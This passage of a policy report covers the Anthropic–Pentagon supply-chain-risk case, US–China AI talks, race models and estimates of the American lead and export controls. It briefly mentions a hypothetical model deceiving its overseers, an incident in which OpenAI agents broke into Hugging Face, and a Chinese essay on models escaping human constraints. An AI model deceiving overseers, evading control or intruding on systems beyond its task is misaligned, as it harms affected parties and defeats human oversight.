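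Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" as covering only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, partly because the same law lists it alongside sabotage. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk the same label. The other judges' concern about unpredictable AI is also hard to limit to Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

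Officials have differed on the ban. In early September a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed it despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and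 the court could rehear this one without overturning the ruling.

### When officials and the public want different things

The Pentagon's position is partly reasonable. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that the military faces uncertainty when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. A commander should not have to wonder during an operation whether a company will object. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, also agrees with the California judge that the government cannot end judicial review by citing national security, and that a company may criticize the government and decline its business.

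The Pentagon could have protected itself by choosing another supplier, which the California court said it was free to do, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move away from Claude. Instead, the government tried to stop defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military. If the California court is right about the motive, officials punished a critic using a power meant to protect the public.

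Even without that motive, the Pentagon's interest differed from the public's. The Pentagon wanted as few limits as possible on its tools, while Americans also have an interest in not being watched. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects them only as well as the law does, and Congress wrote most surveillance law before a machine could read and connect millions of people's records. Anthropic, a private company, was defending a limit that legislators had not considered. But it could drop that limit at any time, and another supplier need not insist on it, so a statute would protect civil liberties better than the good intentions of either Anthropic or the Pentagon.

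In an AI emergency, officials could use the same powers to push a developer to continue when it wanted to stop. Suppose a company found signs that its newest model was deceiving its overseers and decided to withdraw it, while the military was relying on that model in a crisis with China. Officials could threaten to use the Defense Production Act to keep it running. Under the appeals court's broad reading of the 2018 law, they might also argue that a supplier able to withdraw the model for safety reasons was a supply chain risk. No court has considered such a case, but a company's lawyers would have to warn its directors of this risk.

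Congress can give officials the power to halt a dangerous model without letting them order a developer to remove its safeguards. Amodei's proposal partly does this by limiting the blocking power to four named dangers and calling for protection against political favoritism. The limits would have to be clear in advance, because courts work too slowly to correct a mistake during an emergency. The appeals court took about four weeks to refuse Anthropic's urgent request to suspend the designation, and more than six months to rule on whether the designation was lawful.

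## National advantage or global responsibility: the views of governments

A government that can halt a dangerous model still has to decide whose safety comes first. Voters expect it to protect them from both accidents and foreign rivals. In a crisis these duties can conflict, because officials who fear an accident want every developer to stop, while those who fear a rival want their own country's developers to continue.

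### The case for protecting the lead

Officials answer to their own citizens. If a rival country's AI could find flaws in power grids faster than anyone could repair them, a government that had let the rival develop that ability first would have failed at its most basic task, however good its reasons for caution. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November 2026. He said American developers needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

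A lead could also bring economic growth, which pays for armies and gives a country influence abroad. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes Amodei's warning that China "could surpass us economically and militarily" if it built powerful AI first. Others fear that an authoritarian rival could use advanced AI to watch and censor its own people and then sell the same tools abroad, and that countries that relied on its models would find it hard to object.

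A country that is ahead can be more careful, since it can use part of its lead for testing. It also has more to offer in negotiations. In one of the AI Futures Project's games, China wanted a pause but could not get one because it was behind. In 2024 Amodei described an "entente strategy," which he credited to a RAND draft. Under this strategy, allied countries would build powerful AI quickly and keep advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Countries that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI.

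The offer could easily backfire. Leaders in Beijing who took it seriously would have a strong reason to race. In the game Intelligence Rising, players who expected to lose often attacked before the winner could deploy its system.

The value of a lead depends on how long its benefits last. Some officials under President Biden came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance, and their administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. Several of President Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is near. David Sacks defined winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack," which is a reason to sell American chips abroad. Both administrations wanted to beat China, but they moved toward nearly opposite policies on chips.

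The goal is an equally unclear guide in an emergency. If the advantage depends entirely on building AGI first, even a few weeks' pause in training is dangerous when a rival is close behind. If it comes from widespread use, a short pause does little harm, because customers can keep using existing models.

### The case for shared responsibility

Because the worst harms would cross borders, each country's safety depends partly on how careful the others are. Americans and Chinese people both have reason to care whether the other country's developers test their models properly. Being first is also no advantage if the system is out of control, because it would not serve the country that built it.

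Roughly four in five people live outside the United States and China. They share the risk of a catastrophe but cannot vote for the officials who decide whether to accept it. Governments have recognized duties to people in other countries before. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, they agreed on a convention that requires a country to warn others promptly if radiation from an accident could reach them.

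If a race is dangerous enough, a joint slowdown is better even for officials who care only about their own citizens. This answers the objection, from those who put the national lead first, that a president has no right to gamble with Americans' security for the sake of people in other countries. Suppose these officials score the future at 100 if their country leads in safe AI and at 0 if there is a catastrophe. A race carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, and their country has an 80 percent chance of leading if none occurs. A joint slowdown cuts the risk to 5 percent but cuts that chance of leading to 60 percent. The table shows the average score for each option, depending on how the officials score a world in which a rival leads safely. In the last column, the race carries a 30 percent risk of catastrophe.

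| Score for a rival's safe lead | Race, 20% risk | Joint slowdown, 5% risk | Race, 30% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 57 | 56 |
| 32 | 69 | 69 | 60 |
| 50 | 72 | 76 | 63 |
| 80 | 77 | 87 | 67 |

At a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, officials who think a rival's lead would be as bad as a catastrophe should race, while officials who think it would be half as good as their own lead should slow down. At 30 percent, both should slow down. The example uses invented numbers and assumes that the rival keeps its side of the bargain, but it shows that people who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about racing.

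Participants in the Ottawa workshop, who saw no benefits in a Chinese superintelligence, would be near the top row. The facilitators of Intelligence Rising would be much lower if Western countries kept their autonomy. A credible promise that the winner would leave other countries independent would therefore make a slowdown more attractive to both sides, even if nobody changed their mind about AI.

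### Where Washington stands

Trump has said that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

Trump's tone had softened a little by November 19, when he attended a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. He still opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, but said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). He also said that he and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed that guardrails were good (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented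 summit* (2026)). These remarks are compatible if Trump would accept limits agreed with Xi but not rules from an international body.

Other Republicans responded directly to Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would mean losing the competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Bessent said developers should be accountable for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Johnson's objection to a moratorium applies to the United States stopping alone, and is much weaker against a stop that China joins. His claim that companies could regulate themselves is hard to defend two months after the Hugging Face incident.

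The Congress elected in November will have Democratic majorities. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely than before, although it would still need Trump's signature.

Even if Congress wants stricter AI rules at home, it may not want a deal with Beijing. Senate Democratic leader Charles Schumer accused Trump of bowing down to "our adversaries" after Trump met Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin together in Shenzhen. Schumer's anger was probably due in large part to Putin's presence and the war in Ukraine, so it does not show that Democrats would reject an agreement on AI. But a formal treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate, which would require support from both parties.

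### Where Beijing stands

Chinese officials have repeated the same few points all year. In July Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards. In September he told Trump that the two countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). In November he said they should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control," according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026).

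None of these statements includes a call to slow down. A government can support human control in principle while its companies train larger models as fast as they can. On September 14, when reporters asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American debate over slowing AI development, spokesperson Guo Jiakun criticized "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called for open and inclusive development.

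The *Global Times*, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, was blunter. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) cited Chinese experts who argued that Amodei and his Republican critics both wanted to contain China. The telecom analyst Ma Jihua said American companies had grown nervous as Chinese models improved. "No company will actually slow down," Ma said. "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

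Events have partly contradicted Ma, since Anthropic postponed its next training run in November without waiting for anyone else, though only for about six weeks. The suspicion of containment is better founded. In the essay that proposed a slowdown, Amodei also asked Washington to tighten controls on chip exports and crack down on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. He thinks these measures would make a slowdown safe by keeping China from using the extra time to catch up. From Beijing, however, this looks much like a plan to keep China behind, because Americans would slow down a little while making sure that China slows down more.

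A more authoritative publication, the party's theory journal *Qiushi*, has since published a different view. Its November essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

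Sheehan's reaction is informative because he had told Transformer that the party has long thought about AI in terms of its own economic, political and social goals over the next few years. The essay is good evidence that people close to the leadership can now discuss loss of control openly. It is weaker evidence of what the leadership will do, since it did not commit any Chinese developer to any delay.

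### What Trump and Xi have agreed

The two presidents met three times between May and November, and AI came up each time.

| Meeting | Outcome on AI |
|---|---|
| Beijing, May | Agreement to hold a dialogue between the two governments |
| Washington, September | A named dialogue with another round due by November, and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November | According to Bessent, agreement that humans must be involved in major military decisions |

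After the Beijing meeting, Guo said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to govern the technology (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). Officials prepared the September summit in New York, where Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng on September 20. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned talks as the two countries' first on AI under the Trump administration.

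The two governments used different names for their dialogue. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue," using Trump's preferred term for AI of every kind, and said both sides had agreed to the term. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that China's State Council called it the "AI Dialogue." The difference may be harmless, but most people in the debate use "superintelligence" much more narrowly than Trump does, so a promise about "SI" could cover either every chatbot or only a system that does not yet exist.

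In a speech on November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and to discuss how to keep human judgment in control of the technology. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). It could still make a later agreement easier, because two governments that measure danger the same way are more likely to notice it at the same time.

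The incident channel is the part that matters most in an emergency. Some people have compared it to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. By November 17, public statements still had not specified who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

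A hotline also helps only if at least one government knows about an accident, and during the Hugging Face break-in even OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible. A government that does know may hesitate to report the accident, because the details could reveal how advanced its developers' models are.

Bessent considered the agreement on military decisions one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He said AI should not be allowed to act on its own in "major military actions." Biden and Xi agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new commitment would be much broader. But Xiong's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions only human control in general, and EconoTimes notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry described no specific safety mechanism. Until both governments publish the same wording, the evidence for this broader commitment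 is Bessent's description.

Even under the rule as Bessent describes it, a commander could approve an operation and then let AI choose hundreds of targets within it. The rule also covers only military uses of AI, so it would not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in.

Competition continued throughout. On November 16, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. Bessent said the agreement on military AI had "nothing to do with competition." He also said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. If so, a short American pause should be less dangerous than Johnson suggests, although Chinese developers have built strong models with weaker chips.

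Rivals can cooperate and compete at once. The United States and the Soviet Union opened a hotline in 1963 but kept building missiles, and they did not agree to limit long-range ones until 1972. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that analysts likewise valued the September summit, despite the lack of a major breakthrough, because it created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. But if AI advances as fast as Amodei expects, the United States and China will not have nine years to move from a hotline to limits. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

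### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments can do little about the risks that American and Chinese developers take. In the European exercises, ministers could not test a dangerous model themselves, even though their own government had funded its developer. A country whose hospitals and banks depend on a foreign model has even less influence. Its regulators may be able to ban the model, but they cannot order a developer on another continent to stop training, and a ban would not protect the country from an attack by that model.

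An agreement between Washington and Beijing could reduce this danger without giving anyone else a say. After the Shenzhen summit, Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, said, "The big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." He was talking about international norms and courts, but smaller countries could reasonably worry about the same thing when two governments write the rules for AI.

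Countries that are behind in AI have reason to worry that a slowdown would make their disadvantage permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while all others were expected to go without. India never joined, partly because it considered that arrangement discriminatory. A low cap on training would have a similar effect. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a company in India or Brazil could not train a model as powerful as those that American companies already sell. The export ban in Sanders's data center bill could exclude poor countries simply because they have few people to write and enforce the laws it requires.

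Like smaller firms, they would do much better under a waiting period that applied only to the most advanced developers. It would also let poorer countries keep using open models. Qi quotes JPMorgan describing recent Chinese releases as nearly as capable as the leading American models, free to download and much cheaper to run. A government that wants AI tutors or medical advice in a local language might lose more from an agreement that stopped such releases than from one that delayed the next American model.

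China has tried to win these countries over. In July it formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, most of them in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Xi's calls for shared rules also sound more welcoming than Trump's rejection of global regulation. But a partner could get cheap Chinese models and still have no say in how carefully developers such as DeepSeek or Moonshot test their next ones.

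A few middle powers have leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. Together they could make supplies conditional on safety rules. But this would be a large risk, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the United States for their defense. Countries with neither chips nor models would probably have to act as a group to have any influence.

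### Who promoted the idea of a race

Much of the case for putting national advantage first depends on China trying to win a race to superintelligence. Transformer argues that American technology companies promoted the idea of such a race because it helped them. In 2017 Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

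Defense companies made the same argument while seeking military contracts. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI." In its comments on Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

These companies had an obvious interest in making these claims, but the claims could still be true. The companies also used the race to support conflicting policies. Anthropic cited it as a reason to keep advanced chips from China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, said America would win by sharing its technology. Officials therefore have good reason to be suspicious when a lobbyist mentions China, and they need evidence about China itself to learn whether there is a race.

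Transformer reports that China's main plan for spreading AI through its economy concentrates on practical uses in industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 refers only cautiously to exploring paths toward general AI. The Chinese government has also made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. This is very different from the Chinese crash program in RAND's Two Moonshots scenario.

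People who believe in the race can answer that the United States has no such state project either. American companies are racing toward AGI with private money, and Chinese companies could do the same. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (now Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer replies that these companies spend a fraction of what Western developers do, which suggests a weaker effort. But its article came out before the summer of 2026, when Kimi K3 and other Chinese models came close to the American frontier on much smaller budgets. China's government also announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030.

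The commercial competition is clearly real, but there is much less evidence that China's government is racing to build a superintelligence before the United States does. An American official who treats the two as the same may reject a joint slowdown that Beijing would have accepted. Dismissing both, however, could leave the official unprepared if a Chinese company built one without state help.

Talking about an AI race can also help to create one. In the opening line of its 2025 AI plan, the White House declared that the United States was in a race for "global dominance." Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant there said the line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

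## What a developer or country loses by slowing first

Governments and company heads who think they are in a race have to ask what they would lose by slowing down before their rivals do. The answer depends largely on how close the rivals are and how much speed they can gain by being careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) includes both factors in a short mathematical model that researchers still build on.

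### The race model

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *m*, with every value equally likely. Each also chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

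A large *m* means skill matters more than dropping precautions. If *m* is 10, a team that drops every precaution gains at most one point, while greater skill can put a team up to ten points ahead. If *m* is 1, dropping every precaution can make up for any lack of skill.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

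In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Since all the teams are in the same position, they settle on a safety level that none wants to change if the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium). We can find that level by considering what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *d*.

- Its chance of winning rises by *d*/*m*. With two teams, this is the chance that the rival was ahead by less than *d*, and the result is the same for any number of teams. Winning is worth *s* to the team and a rival's win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. The team therefore gains *d* × *se*/*m*.
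- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case its system is now less likely to be safe. The team therefore loses *d*/*n*.

At the equilibrium the gain equals the loss, so *se*/*m* = 1/*n*, which gives

*s* = *m*/(*ne*).

If the result is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give.

With *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80 percent. If two teams mind losing only half as much, so that *e* = 0.5, both choose complete safety and the chance of disaster falls to zero. Real rivals could not remove all risk by becoming friendlier, but much of the danger in the model comes from hostility.

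Using the same numbers, suppose two teams have *m* = 1 and *e* = 1, and one chooses complete safety while the other stays at a safety level of 0.5. The careful team now wins only if its capability is more than 0.5 above its rival's, so its chance of winning falls from 50 to 12.5 percent. The chance of disaster falls only from 50 to about 44 percent, because the other team usually wins. If both teams chose complete safety, each would keep its 50 percent chance of winning and there would be no disaster.

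### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, or everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *m* = 1:

| Teams | *e* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
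| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap, *g*, between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to accept a safety level *g* below the leader's, which is not worthwhile as long as the leader's own level is no higher than *g*/*e*. The leader can therefore be careful without being overtaken only if the gap is large.

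In 2013 the authors thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That is much less true now, since companies publish test scores and outside groups rank new models soon after release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in October on an index kept by the research group Epoch AI, while a newer Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. A company in a race that close could lose its place within weeks if it slowed alone. If all American developers slowed together, the larger gap with China would matter instead.

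### What the model leaves out

Each team in the model chooses once and cannot change its choice after seeing what the others do. The teams also cannot make agreements, although Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams might.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model also assumes a disaster is equally bad for every team. A developer that could face lawsuits or lose customers after its own accident has more reason for caution than this assumption implies. Precautions also do not always slow a team down. OpenAI had to halt part of its research for a review after the Hugging Face incident, so better safeguards in May might have saved time.

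*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment. When the danger is low, both race without stopping. When it is high, only holding back is stable. In between, either can be stable, so a firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. This supports Geoffrey Irving's view that a great enough danger removes the dilemma. But in this model, the firms may still race even if safety research advances almost as fast as AI itself.

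*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes, more bleakly, that players in its winner-takes-all race ignore the danger however large it is, because a catastrophe would hurt them equally whether they waited or not. This holds only if waiting doesn't make a catastrophe less likely. But a company whose own system might cause the catastrophe can reduce the danger by holding that system back.

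Teams that choose only once may take more risks when they know how close the race is. But firms that can respond to each other need to know what their rivals are doing to tell whether a slowdown is holding. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder for firms to keep to a slower pace.

Falling behind seems to make a developer or country more dangerous. The title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states this result, and in Intelligence Rising, players in second place often attacked the leader. A leader that slows down might therefore make its closest rival less desperate, a benefit that none of the models includes.

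### How many months the lead is worth

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each major open-weight model, Raschka found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. On December 3 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because the leading open models are Chinese, the lag is also a rough measure of the American lead over China.

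The size of the lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since. If nobody releases a better open model within six months of that release, the lag will reach about eight months, even if Chinese developers are working as fast as ever.

How far open models lag also depends on the skill. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the lag for hacking at six to seven months, longer than the four months that Epoch AI reports as this year's average on its general index. Part of the difference is timing, because the best open model in Barry's comparison was Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not yet public. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested Kimi on simulated computer networks. Its report, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs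 comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), matches Kimi with a model Anthropic released in June, about five months before Kimi's weights came out. AISI estimated a gap of four to seven months in July and thinks it has broadly held.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably a better guide to how it handles unfamiliar work. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Kimi was three points behind the top model on another index and ahead of GPT-6 Astra. A small gap in points does not show how long a developer would need to close it.

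All these figures compare released models, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. In an emergency, officials would need to know what unreleased models each side has, which public rankings don't show.

### A much larger lead in computing power

The United States is further ahead in chips than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centers, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units on its roofs to estimate how much power its computers could use, then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales. The site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Their estimates range from 36,000 to 141,000 chips, so the share could be about 3 to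 12 percent.

The gap is also wide in broader figures, which are less likely to mislead than a comparison of two buildings. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the United States has received about 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 and China about 10 percent, a ratio of about seven to one.

The gap looks much smaller when measured in electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts American data centers at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and Chinese ones at more than 24, a ratio of a little over two to one. But a gigawatt supports less AI computing in China, because Huawei's chips are less efficient than Nvidia's and many data centers do not run AI at all. The paper also notes that published estimates of China's capacity differ by a factor of 15, so any exact ratio is open to some doubt.

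These ratios are hard to reconcile with a lag of a few months. The blogger Scott Alexander estimates that ten times the computing power gives a lead of one to two years. By that rule, a sevenfold advantage should give a lead of about 10 to 20 months. The lag may be shorter because American computing power is split among several companies, which use much of it to serve customers. Chinese developers may also make up for their lack of chips by learning from American models.

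### What safety rules would take from the lead

Alexander's rule comes from the Astral Codex Ten essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, written before the slowdown debate of 2026. The essay considers laws like California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which mainly require companies to test for catastrophic dangers, publish safety policies and report serious incidents. Alexander guessed that the testing might cost $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or 0.1 percent of the training cost. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise this to about 1 percent. Independent audits and tracking chips' locations might add another 1 percent.

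Under the rules, an American developer that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as large. By Alexander's own conversion of size into time, the rules would use up about three to six days of the lead, because a 2 percent increase is less than a hundredth of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale.

Opponents such as David Sacks think safety regulation threatens the American position. The best argument for their view is that rules tend to accumulate. Alexander considers ten rules that each raise the cost of training by 10 percent. Together they would make training about 2.6 times as expensive and shorten the American lead by roughly 5 to 10 months, which could decide a close race. But the laws Alexander examined are much less burdensome, and opponents would need to show which future rules would add up to such a burden.

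Alexander's estimate for disclosure laws is also little help in judging pacing, because the proposals of 2026 would restrict developers far more than those laws do. The AI Futures Project suggested minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research that would leave companies only 5 percent for making models more capable. Someone who accepts the estimate can still worry that a waiting period or a halt would give away the lead.

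The table tests this with a six-month lead, the middle of the AI Futures Project's range for July. The delays for the two waiting periods come from Gould and Bostock. The last column assumes that Chinese developers advance at half their usual pace while the Americans are delayed. That is roughly the pace implied by the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need a year to catch up if American companies halted.

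| Slowdown in the United States | Delay | Lead left if China keeps its pace | Lead left if China advances at half its pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that add 2% to training costs | 3–6 days | about 178 days | about 180 days |
| 14-day wait for new models | 37 days | 145 days | 164 days |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | 56 days | 119 days |
| One-year halt | 365 days | none; China is 183 days ahead | almost none |

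The United States would keep a lead after a 14-day wait on either assumption, but it might lose it with a 60-day wait. If the lead is only the 93 days that Raschka measured and China keeps its pace, the 60-day wait would put the United States a month behind. If China slows to half its pace, 30 days of the lead would remain. The half-pace column probably overstates the lead left after short delays, because Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time. But the delay builds up over several models, so a government could see the lead shrinking and end the policy before the lead was gone.

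### Whether China would slow down too

The last column matters most to people who want the United States to slow down first. Chinese developers can learn from an American model through distillation, which means sending it large numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. They can also use published American research, and spies can steal algorithms or weights. The AI Futures Project expects a slowdown in the United States to slow China as well, because there would be less to copy.

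The best evidence comes from Chinese developers. In internal discussions in October, researchers at DeepSeek estimated that the gap with the best American models could grow to nine months, from about three to six, if they could no longer use distillation. The Information reported the estimate, and Parekh (2026) summarizes that reporting in *China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*. DeepSeek's staff know how their models learn and had little reason to exaggerate their weakness to each other, but the estimate is still a forecast from a single company.

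Anthropic and OpenAI have been trying to block distillation more aggressively since September. Chinese researchers say the two companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. Moonshot still released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a Chinese commentary, treats the release as a clear counterexample to the claim that Chinese models depend entirely on distillation. Moonshot also credits original design for the jump in Kimi K3, its previous flagship.

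Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that Moonshot can build strong models under the new restrictions, but the company could have collected American outputs before September and used them afterward. Its next generation of models will be a better test. Most likely, both accounts are partly right and Chinese developers would continue more slowly if the Americans slowed.

Blocking distillation should widen the American lead, which leaves more room to slow down. An American slowdown also holds Chinese developers back by giving them less to copy, but only while they are still copying American models. Officials who count on both benefits in full would be counting some of the same months of lead twice.

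### Chips may matter more than the slowdown

Export controls affect the lead far more than the safety laws Alexander considered. Alexander cites Institute for Progress projections that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 without smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate, and about twice as much with direct sales of advanced American chips to China. If these ratios persisted, going from 10 to 2 would shorten the lead by about 8 to 17 months under Alexander's rule, compared with three to six days for the safety laws. Alexander therefore finds it odd that Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race while trying to loosen controls on chips.

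The Trump administration has since tightened them. A rule that took effect on November 19 requires data centers abroad to get a US license to use advanced chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. It also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Existing data centers have 90 days to get a license.

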